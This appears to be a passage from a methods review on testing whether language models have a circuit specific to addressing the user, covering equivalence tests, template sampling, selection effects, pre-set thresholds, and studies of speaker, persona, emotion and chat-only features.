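A test can show that an effect is too small to matter, but no test can show that it is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out. The researcher first has to choose the smallest effect that would matter. Studies of back pain often use 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, because patients say they feel slightly better after a change of that size. For a circuit, the choice could depend on how much ablating it harms performance on chats. If the ablation lowers the score on chats by 30 points, a researcher might treat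 a change of up to 3 points on screenplays as negligible.

The next step is an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a common version made of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 3 points, the first tests whether the loss is below 3 and the second whether it is above −3. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can reject any effect larger than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and 3.

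Small margins require many prompts. Let $q$ be the share of prompts on which the ablation changes whether the answer is right. If the true loss is zero, an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with margin $m$ requires about

$$n = q\left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{m}\right)^2$$

independent prompts. For $q = 0.05$, this is about 170 prompts for a margin of 5 points, 480 for 3 points and 4,300 for 1 point. If the true loss is 2 points, a margin of 3 points requires about 3,100 prompts instead of 480.

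*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a similar formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282. That value gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success, but both have to succeed, so the chance of passing is about 60%. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

The timing matters because a researcher who has seen the results can always choose a margin wide enough for them to pass. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on model activations, reviewers suggested a margin of 7 points after the researchers had inspected the main results, so the study labels the test exploratory. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin that the data support, roughly the size of the observed effect plus 1.645 standard errors. For a loss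 of 1 point with a standard error of 1 point, this is 2.6 points. Readers can then decide whether 2.6 points would matter.

Gupta and colleagues show why "no significant effect" should be distinguished from "no effect". They describe the 7.8-point decrease in Qwen3-4B as uncertain, but when they repeated the test with a more precise version of the model, the decrease was 11.1 points and significant. Only their separate experiment with 196 free-form questions supports a claim of no effect, because the 0.7-point change passed an equivalence test with a margin chosen beforehand.

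### Templates, authors and works as samples

The calculations above treat every prompt as independent evidence. Sentences generated from the same template are not independent, however many there are, because anything peculiar to the template affects all of them.

Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his thought experiment, in which two researchers each pick some nouns and verbs at random and compare people's performance on them. One finds significantly higher scores for nouns, and the other for verbs. Each result might well recur with new participants and the same words, but neither researcher has tested whether it would recur with new words.

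The same problem affects tests of language models. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark contains 100 mathematics questions rewritten as templates, with 50 variants of each. Its developers found that models did worse on the variants than on the original questions, and took this as evidence that the models could not really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that treats the templates as a sample from a larger population. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change, although each model had answered 5,000 variants.

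A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If $n$ prompts come from templates with $k$ prompts each, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in the loss lies between templates, the prompts are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.3$, 1,000 prompts from 10 templates are worth about 33 independent prompts. Increasing the total to 10,000 prompts from the same 10 templates adds almost nothing, but spreading 1,000 prompts over 100 templates raises their worth to 270. With only one template, the researcher cannot even estimate $\rho$.

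To get a valid confidence interval, the researcher can draw whole templates at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. The researcher then calculates the difference between the losses on chats and screenplays, using all the prompts in the drawn templates. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Długosz and colleagues resampled templates this way 2,000 times for each model and prompt format.

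The researcher should sample natural texts by whole work, or by author if the sample includes several works by the same person. For example, the thousands of quotations in the Quote Annotator test set come from only six novels, so they provide little evidence about novels in general. The researcher should likewise sample chats by user, since one user may have contributed many conversations.

Templates can also change the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that required GPT-2 small to match a verb to its subject. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. If researchers use one template for chats and another for screenplays, they could find equally separate circuits that have nothing to do with dialogue. They should compare the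 difference between chats and screenplays with the difference between templates within each format.

### Selection and held-out texts

Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, each of which matters as much for chats as for screenplays. A researcher ablates each head in turn and measures the difference between the losses on chats and screenplays, with a standard error of 2 points. By chance, about 50 heads will show a significant difference at the 5% level, and the largest difference in favour of chats will typically be about 6.5 points. If the researcher selects that head and tests it again on the same texts, it will look specific to chats because it was selected for its large difference on those texts, but its expected difference on new texts is zero.

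One remedy is to require stronger evidence when testing many components. In the Holm correction for 1,000 components, the researcher ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999, and so on, stopping at the first failure. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%. It does not correct the exaggerated size of the selected effects, so the researcher still has to measure them on new texts. If the researcher tests all the selected heads together as one circuit on those texts, that single test needs no correction.

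A search can produce convincing results even when there is nothing to find. In one neuroscience experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many interpretability methods find plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A simple check for a chat circuit is to shuffle the labels "chat" and "screenplay" within each matched pair and repeat the whole search. If the shuffled search finds heads that look equally specific, the original result is not evidence of a chat circuit.

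Held-out texts should include frames that the researcher did not use to find the circuit. A researcher who found it by comparing chats with screenplays could test it on stage plays, interviews and forum threads. One screenplay format is a single sample of the possible frames, so results from it alone are weak evidence for a claim about all depicted conversations.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

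Researchers can adjust a conclusion in many ways after seeing the data, even when they use new texts. They can prevent this by deciding beforehand which results would lead to which conclusion. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Bag of Concepts?*, a study of how models represent who did what to whom.

"The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same words but assign the roles differently. Earlier researchers had identified a small part of the residual stream whose contents can be translated into words. Dawlah and colleagues asked whether this part also represents the roles. They tested three models on 600 families of four sentences, each crossing a person's role with their position in the sentence. Every statistical test used the family rather than the sentence as its unit. The sentences used to find the directions for the roles shared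 no templates or people with the test sentences.

The researchers then pushed the activations along the direction for a role and measured whether this changed which person the model connected with the role. They compared the results with pushes of the same strength in other directions, such as one for a person not mentioned in the sentence. Each result had to fall into one of four categories:

| Outcome | Main requirements |
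|---|---|
| Positive | A significant effect of at least 0.5 standard deviations, larger than the range of the control results, in at least two of three sentence types |
| Indistinguishable from controls | A significant effect within the range of the control results |
| Clean negative | No significant effect, and a confidence interval less than 1 standard deviation wide |
| Uninterpretable | The push changed the model's answers too little, or no more than the strongest control did |

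All three models fell into the second category. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push changed the score by −0.18, but the control push, for an absent person, changed it by −0.22. Without this control, a general disturbance might have looked like an effect on the roles.

The requirements for a clean negative are too weak. An interval from −0.05 to 0.90 would meet them, even though it includes effects well above 0.5, the threshold for a meaningful effect. Requiring the whole interval to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 would fix this. The scheme also needs a fifth category, "unresolved", for non-significant results with wide intervals.

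A second experiment ablated the same part of the residual stream. The result counted as evidence only if the drop in performance on roles exceeded the drop on a recall task by at least 5% of normal performance. The ablation also had to do more damage than a random ablation, and the intact model's accuracy on the two tasks had to be within 2 points. Gemma-3-27B-IT met all the conditions, with a difference of 27.5%. Gemma-3-12B had almost the same difference, 27.3%, but its result did not count because the intact model's accuracy on the two tasks differed by more than 2 points.

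It is unclear how the researchers applied this accuracy condition. Gemma-3-12B failed it for one ablated token and passed it for another, but an intact model's accuracy cannot depend on which token they later ablate. Thresholds are most useful when readers can recalculate every pass or fail decision from the published numbers.

### Seeds, settings and other models

Repeating an experiment with new random seeds measures only the variation due to those seeds. Dawlah and colleagues used up to five seeds when they tried to read the roles from the activations, but the seeds changed only the random control. A more demanding repetition of a chat experiment would draw new texts, search for the circuit again and choose new random components for the control.

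The search settings also affect which circuit is found. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing how a method combined scores and which replacement values it used produced an almost completely different circuit for the same task, with a Jaccard index of 0.086. If a circuit looks specific to chats under only one reasonable choice of settings, the researcher should also report the results under the others.

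A claim about language models in general requires testing more than one model. In the ablation experiment, only Gemma-3-27B-IT's result met the conditions, and Qwen3.6-27B showed no comparable damage. Gemma-3-27B-IT was also the only model with instruction tuning, so the cause could be its size, its training or something else. For a chat circuit, the second model should come from another family, because models in one family often share training data, architecture and chat markers.

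### What each claim requires

Each claim below also needs the evidence for the claims listed before it, except that a component does not have to be more active in chats than in other texts. All the tests should use new texts and count each template, user or work as one sample.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The circuit is active in chats | Measurements on chats with varied topics and wording. A claim that it is more active in chats than elsewhere also needs a direct comparison with matched control texts |
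| The model needs the circuit for chats | An ablation that harms chats more than ablating random components of the same number and kind does |
| The model needs the circuit more for chats than for the nearest control | A direct test showing that the ablation does more damage to chats, with similar accuracy on both texts before the ablation and a check for backup components. A claim that the control is unaffected also needs an equivalence test |
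| The circuit is separate from the machinery for the control | A double dissociation in which each ablation passes an equivalence test on the text it should spare, patching that transfers information within each frame but not between them, and a search that finds no shared components needed for both |

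## What studies of speakers and chat features have found

The studies below examined how chat models represent speakers and what chat training adds to a model. None of them ablated a user-addressing circuit on both chats and matched control texts, so they can make a hypothesis about such a circuit more or less likely but can't establish that the circuit is specific to dialogue. The strength of each study's evidence depends mainly on what it compared with the chats.

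### The Assistant, personas and story characters

Danilov and colleagues compared Gemma-3-4B-IT as assistant, persona and storyteller. They started with 100 everyday messages to a chatbot and derived 75 variants of each, one for every combination of 25 emotions and three targets (the model, the user or a third person), which gave 7,500 Assistant samples. They then combined each sample with four system prompts to make 30,000 Roleplay samples. The prompts gave the model the persona of a dog ("You are a dog named Poppy"), a janitor, an English teacher called Jane or a factory robot. In the 5,000 Story samples, the user asked for a story in which a character expressed one of the emotions. The model wrote 50 tokens in response to each of the 42,500 prompts.

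The researchers recorded sparse autoencoder features in layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34 layers. They looked at the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's, at each "you" in the user's message and at each "I" in the reply. Three filters then removed features that

- were active in too few samples (under 40% for the tokens between turns, or 60% for pronouns)
- were about equally common in all the settings
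- failed the rephrasing test described earlier.

They also kept a feature only if steering with it had a consistent effect on the model's output. In the three layers, 108 of 11,755, 225 of 31,357 and 196 of 26,364 active features remained.

A feature counted as present in a setting if its mean activation there was at least half of its highest mean in any setting. The Assistant shared few features with Story but many with Roleplay:

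| Features present in both settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and Story | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Assistant and Roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Roleplay and Story | 7 | 14 | 7 |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that personas keep a core of features associated with the Assistant that story characters lack. If so, a model might also use features when addressing its user that it doesn't use for characters. However, the counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

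One problem is the filter for features that are equally common everywhere. It uses the normalised entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

where the six categories are the Assistant, the four personas and Story. To obtain $p_i$, the researchers take the share of samples in category $i$ in which the feature is active and divide it by the sum of these shares over all six categories. They discard the feature if $H$ is above 0.95. A feature that is active in every sample has $H = 1$, so the filter removes it. If a feature is active in every Assistant and Roleplay sample but in no stories, $H$ is 0.90 and the feature stays. If it is also active in just 20% of the stories, $H$ rises to 0.955 and the filter removes it.

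The filter therefore discards the features we would expect from a model that used the same mechanisms for every speaker. This makes sense for a study of how the settings differ, but it means the small overlap between Assistant and Story can't show that the model shares few mechanisms between them. Comparing the other two rows of the table is fairer, because the filter treats a feature missing only from Story the same as one missing only from the Assistant setting.

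In two thirds of the Roleplay samples, the user's message was identical to one in the Assistant setting, and only the system prompt differed. The story requests had entirely different wording. The shared messages may partly explain why Roleplay shares more features with the Assistant than the stories do.

### What the Story setting could not control for

The story requests contained no "you", so the study could not control for address. Danilov and colleagues therefore left out some features (7, 19 and 8 in the three layers), which may be the most relevant ones for a user-addressing circuit. The stories also had different characters from the personas, so the study could not compare Jane answering a user with Jane talking to someone in a story.

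Every story was also the model's reply in a chat, so the tokens between turns were the same chat markers as in the other settings, and they came before the story's first word. A feature at these tokens can respond to the request for a story, but not to the characters' dialogue, which comes later. The study therefore compares three kinds of chat, and results could differ for a screenplay or novel outside a chat.

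One version of the rephrasing test was a useful control for the request itself because the model had to continue an opening instead. In this version, about 60% of the features found only in Story were no longer active often enough to pass the filter. These features apparently helped start a story on request but were not needed to continue one.

The same control separated two features that otherwise looked alike. Both distinguished the Assistant from personas and story characters, and a feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved similarly. The table gives the share of samples in which each feature was active on at least one token.

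| Feature | Assistant | Personas | Requested story | Continued story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4360 | 7.7% | 91–100% | 100% | 20.5% |
| Gemma 133 | 4.3% | 45–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 101460 | 0% | 99.8–100% | 100% | 85.8% |

Without the last column, feature 4360 would look like a feature for stories in general. Feature 133 follows the characters' speech more closely. Strengthening this feature made the writing more literary, and pushing the activations in the opposite direction made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a part.

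The 45% for feature 133 comes from Jane, whose style is closest to the Assistant's, while the other personas were all above 97%. Turn markers were the same for every persona, so this fits other evidence that models represent a speaker's role from writing style as well as turn markers.

Feature 133 was also active in some ordinary chats. When users expressed stress, it was active in up to 23% of the Assistant samples. The researchers then continued 12 emotional and 12 neutral chats for ten turns each, with another language model playing the user. The feature's average activation was 72% of its usual persona level in the emotional chats and 0.9% in the neutral ones. The Llama feature was inactive at the start of the emotional chats but reached its usual persona level by the fourth turn. The researchers chose emotional prompts that were likely to activate these features, so the results don't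 show how often the features are active in ordinary chats. But if the researchers had sampled only short, calm chats, both features could have seemed inactive whenever the model spoke as itself.

### Steering and the Llama check

Danilov and colleagues also steered the model with each feature to test the feature's effect on the output. They used 12 prompts that asked the model about itself, assigned it a persona or requested a story. For each feature they generated 72 answers, half with the feature strengthened and half with the activations pushed in the opposite direction. A language model described the effects. Its decisions about whether an effect was present matched a human's for 92% of a sample of 191 answers.

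The three layers had 8, 5 and 2 features that made personas behave like the Assistant, for example by offering help or mentioning that they were an AI. One that made the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona. All but one of the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of the Story samples.

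This is not good evidence that story characters lack these traits, because a request for a story has no upset user to comfort. A better control would be a story in which one character comforts another, with measurements taken just before the second character speaks.

The researchers also steered with 50 random directions per layer. In layer 9, 72% of them passed the consistency test used for real features, as did 60% in layer 17 and 40% in layer 22. A consistent effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a particular function. But none of the 86 random directions that passed made the model behave like the Assistant. At the rate found for the selected features, we would expect three or four to do so, which gives some support to the idea that the Assistant features are special.

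Steering shows what a feature can do when it is unusually strong, but not that the model needs the feature. Danilov and colleagues decided against ablation because removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. Other features may have carried the same information. Ablating groups of related features might avoid this problem, but they did not report such a test.

They repeated the study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using sparse autoencoders from a different research group. In the three layers they examined, the Assistant shared 0, 2 and 4 features with Story and 45, 27 and 34 with Roleplay. So the pattern is not limited to Gemma or to one set of autoencoders. But they used the same prompts and filters, so the replication has the same weaknesses as the original study when used to test specificity.

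### The present speaker and the other speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues used closer controls in their study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. From the dialogues between a human and an assistant described earlier, they extracted four vectors for each of 171 emotions:

| | During the human's turns | During the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
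| The assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two "present speaker" vectors matched, and so did the two "other speaker" vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were almost at right angles to the other-speaker vectors. If the model had one representation for the user and another for the assistant, the vectors in each row should have been similar.

The result held when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with ordinary names, both in plain transcripts and in stories told by the assistant, so the representations appear to apply to any two speakers. The study shows the similarities in charts without giving their values in the text. In a related comparison, the researchers used prompts that implied an emotion without naming it. The activations of the present-speaker vectors and of vectors extracted from third-person stories had a mean $r^2$ of 0.66, so one set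 accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the other.

This is better evidence about specificity than the overlap between Assistant and Story, because the dialogue stayed the same while the names and the frame changed. But each dialogue had only two speakers, so the "other speaker" was always the addressee. A scene like the one where Penny turns from Leonard to Amy would separate the two roles. The "other speaker" vectors also seem to include how the current speaker might react, so they may not represent only the other person's emotion.

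The researchers also found that emotion vectors extracted from third-person stories can influence what the model says as the assistant, which similarity between vectors would not show on its own. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and calculated an Elo score for each activity, which rises when the model prefers it to others. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points. The experiment covered only emotions and tested only the effect of story vectors on the assistant's choices, not the reverse, so a circuit that links "you" to the user could still behave differently.

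The researchers also looked for a representation of a character's emotion that persisted even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. A classifier trained on several kinds of dialogue chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But on a large collection of natural documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. Without the natural documents, the researchers might have concluded that they had found the representation.

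In their experiments with characters, Bogdan and Lindsey also found that one part of Qwen3-32B's activations represented an earlier character introduced by whoever was currently speaking, the user or the assistant. The model could therefore keep track of who had said what without a fixed part of its activations for each speaker. A circuit that identifies the addressee could work in the same way, representing the addressee as "the other speaker" in both a chat and a screenplay.

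### How a crosscoder labels features chat-only

The studies above compare different texts within one model. A crosscoder instead compares how a base model and the chat model made from it process the same text. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using both web pages and chats.

For each token, a crosscoder reads both models' activations and calculates a single activation $f_j$ for each feature $j$. It then uses these values to rebuild the activations of both models:

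$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature has a direction $d_j^{\text{base}}$ in the base model and a direction $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the chat model, and $b$ is a constant. If the direction in the base model has shrunk to zero, the feature contributes nothing to rebuilding that model's activations. The relative lengths of the two directions give a score:

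$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A feature scores 0.5 if its directions in the base and chat models are equally long, and 1 if it has no direction in the base model. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if it scores at least 0.9.

### Two ways to mislabel a shared feature

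The standard crosscoder can label a feature chat-only even if both models have it. To encourage the crosscoder to use few features at a time, training adds a penalty for each active feature:

$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

A feature may be strong in the chat model and weak in the base model. Including the weak version would make the copy of the base model's activations slightly more accurate, but this gain may be smaller than the added penalty. Training then reduces the feature's base direction to zero, and the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

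The other artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two. Suppose both models represent a request for help with a direction of length 1, and the activation is 10. A single shared feature has a penalty of $10 \times (1 + 1) = 20$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active together also have a total penalty of $10 + 10 = 20$, and they rebuild the activations equally well. The training loss therefore does not favour the shared feature, although it is the correct description.

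To detect these mistakes, the researchers measured how well each supposed chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. For each model $M$, they found the multiplier $\beta$ that brought the feature's contribution as close as possible to the real activations $h^M$, and then compared the two multipliers:

$$\beta_j^M = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i) d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^M(x_i)\right\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

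As a simplified example, suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens. If the chat model's activations contain its direction on all 100 and the base model's contain it at the same strength on 40, $\nu$ is 0.4. A value near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means both models have it. The researchers also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. A high ratio in the rebuilt part indicates decoupling, because other features supplied the same information, while a high ratio in the missed part indicates shrinkage.

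They then trained another crosscoder with a method called BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit of about 100 active features per token. Because the length of a direction no longer matters, nothing in training pushes it toward zero. Splitting a shared feature is also wasteful, because it uses two of those places instead of one. In the table, a chat-only label counts as false if $\nu$ was above 0.6.

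| Base and chat models compared | Chat-only, standard method | False labels | Chat-only, BatchTopK | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |

BatchTopK has the opposite bias. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it takes priority over a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. The method may therefore miss some features that chat training added. When the researchers removed this bias, they found more chat-only features, but the additional ones were affected by decoupling.

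### Causal results for chat-only features

To test whether the features mattered, Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model's activations into those of the chat model. They took the base model's activations in the middle layer, added the contributions of a set of features $S$, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

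They then used the KL divergence to compare the predictions with those of the unaltered chat model on 512 chats. Without any added features, the divergence was more than three times as large over the first few tokens of a reply as over the whole reply. The start of the reply is also where a model has to stop continuing the user's message and address the user instead.

Switching all the features to their chat versions removed 78% of the difference over the first few tokens and 59% over whole replies. The researchers also ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$ and tested the upper and lower halves separately. The upper half removed 50% of the early difference and the lower half only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half, as we would expect if many of its high scores were artefacts. Ranking those features by the corrected ratios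 instead identified the more important ones.

The two halves contained the same number of features, so the comparison is fairly convincing evidence that features specific to the chat model help to produce its replies. But over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was at least as useful as the part it captured.

Steering individual features gave similar evidence. Strengthening a feature for harmful requests made the chat model begin its answer to "How do I make cheese?" with a refusal, although it then gave some general information.

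None of these experiments measured the features' effect when the model reads a novel, screenplay or forum thread. The experiments support the claim that certain features matter in chats and that chat training changed the model's activations, but they don't show that the features matter only in chats. Researchers could test this by removing the same features from the chat model while it reads each kind of control text and measuring how much worse it performs.

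### New features on old texts, and old features in new ones

As explained earlier, a chat-only feature in this sense need not be active only in chats. All four combinations in this table are possible, and the examples are invented:

| | Active only in chats | Active in chats and screenplays |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the chat model has the feature** | A feature that detects the assistant marker | A feature for requests for help, which also responds when Ben asks Ana |
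| **Both models have the feature** | A feature for interviews that chat training has limited to chats | A feature for a change of speaker |

A feature added by chat training may also be active on screenplays, because training only rewards better replies in chats and does not have to stop the feature from responding to similar text elsewhere. For example, a feature that detects requests or jokes may respond to them in both chats and screenplays. Minder and colleagues found chat-only features for requests and for jokes, including one for requests to rewrite something.

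Another chat-only feature responds to questions about personal experiences. Its maximum activation was 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" The two questions are nearly a minimal pair for whether the question addresses the model. But both were in a user's turn, so the comparison doesn't test whether the feature would respond if Ben asked Ana the first question in a screenplay.

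Chat markers don't explain all the chat-only features either. An independent crosscoder trained without the chat template still had 265 of its 16,384 features labelled chat-only. Many of these labels may be false because the crosscoder used the standard method.

Conversely, an older feature could now be used only in chats, because training can change when a feature is active without changing its direction. Minder and colleagues found some evidence of such changes. In the standard crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature with almost the same direction. In 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts. The base and chat models therefore seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. The study did not establish whether any of these features had become limited to chats.

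*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, describes a sparse autoencoder feature that responded strongly to prompts in the model's "Human:" and "Assistant:" format. In ordinary text, the same feature seemed to represent dialogue and the idea of an assistant. The autoencoder's training text did not include the chat format, so it could not have learned the feature from those markers.

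The result suggests that Claude 3 Sonnet uses some of the same features for written dialogue and for conversations with its user. It does not show that the feature existed before chat training, because the researchers examined only the trained chat model. They speculate that the feature helps represent the assistant's persona but say its use is unclear. Researchers could test whether the feature belongs to a user-addressing circuit by ablating it in the flat-tyre chat and screenplay and checking whether the model still distinguishes "your" from "his" in each.
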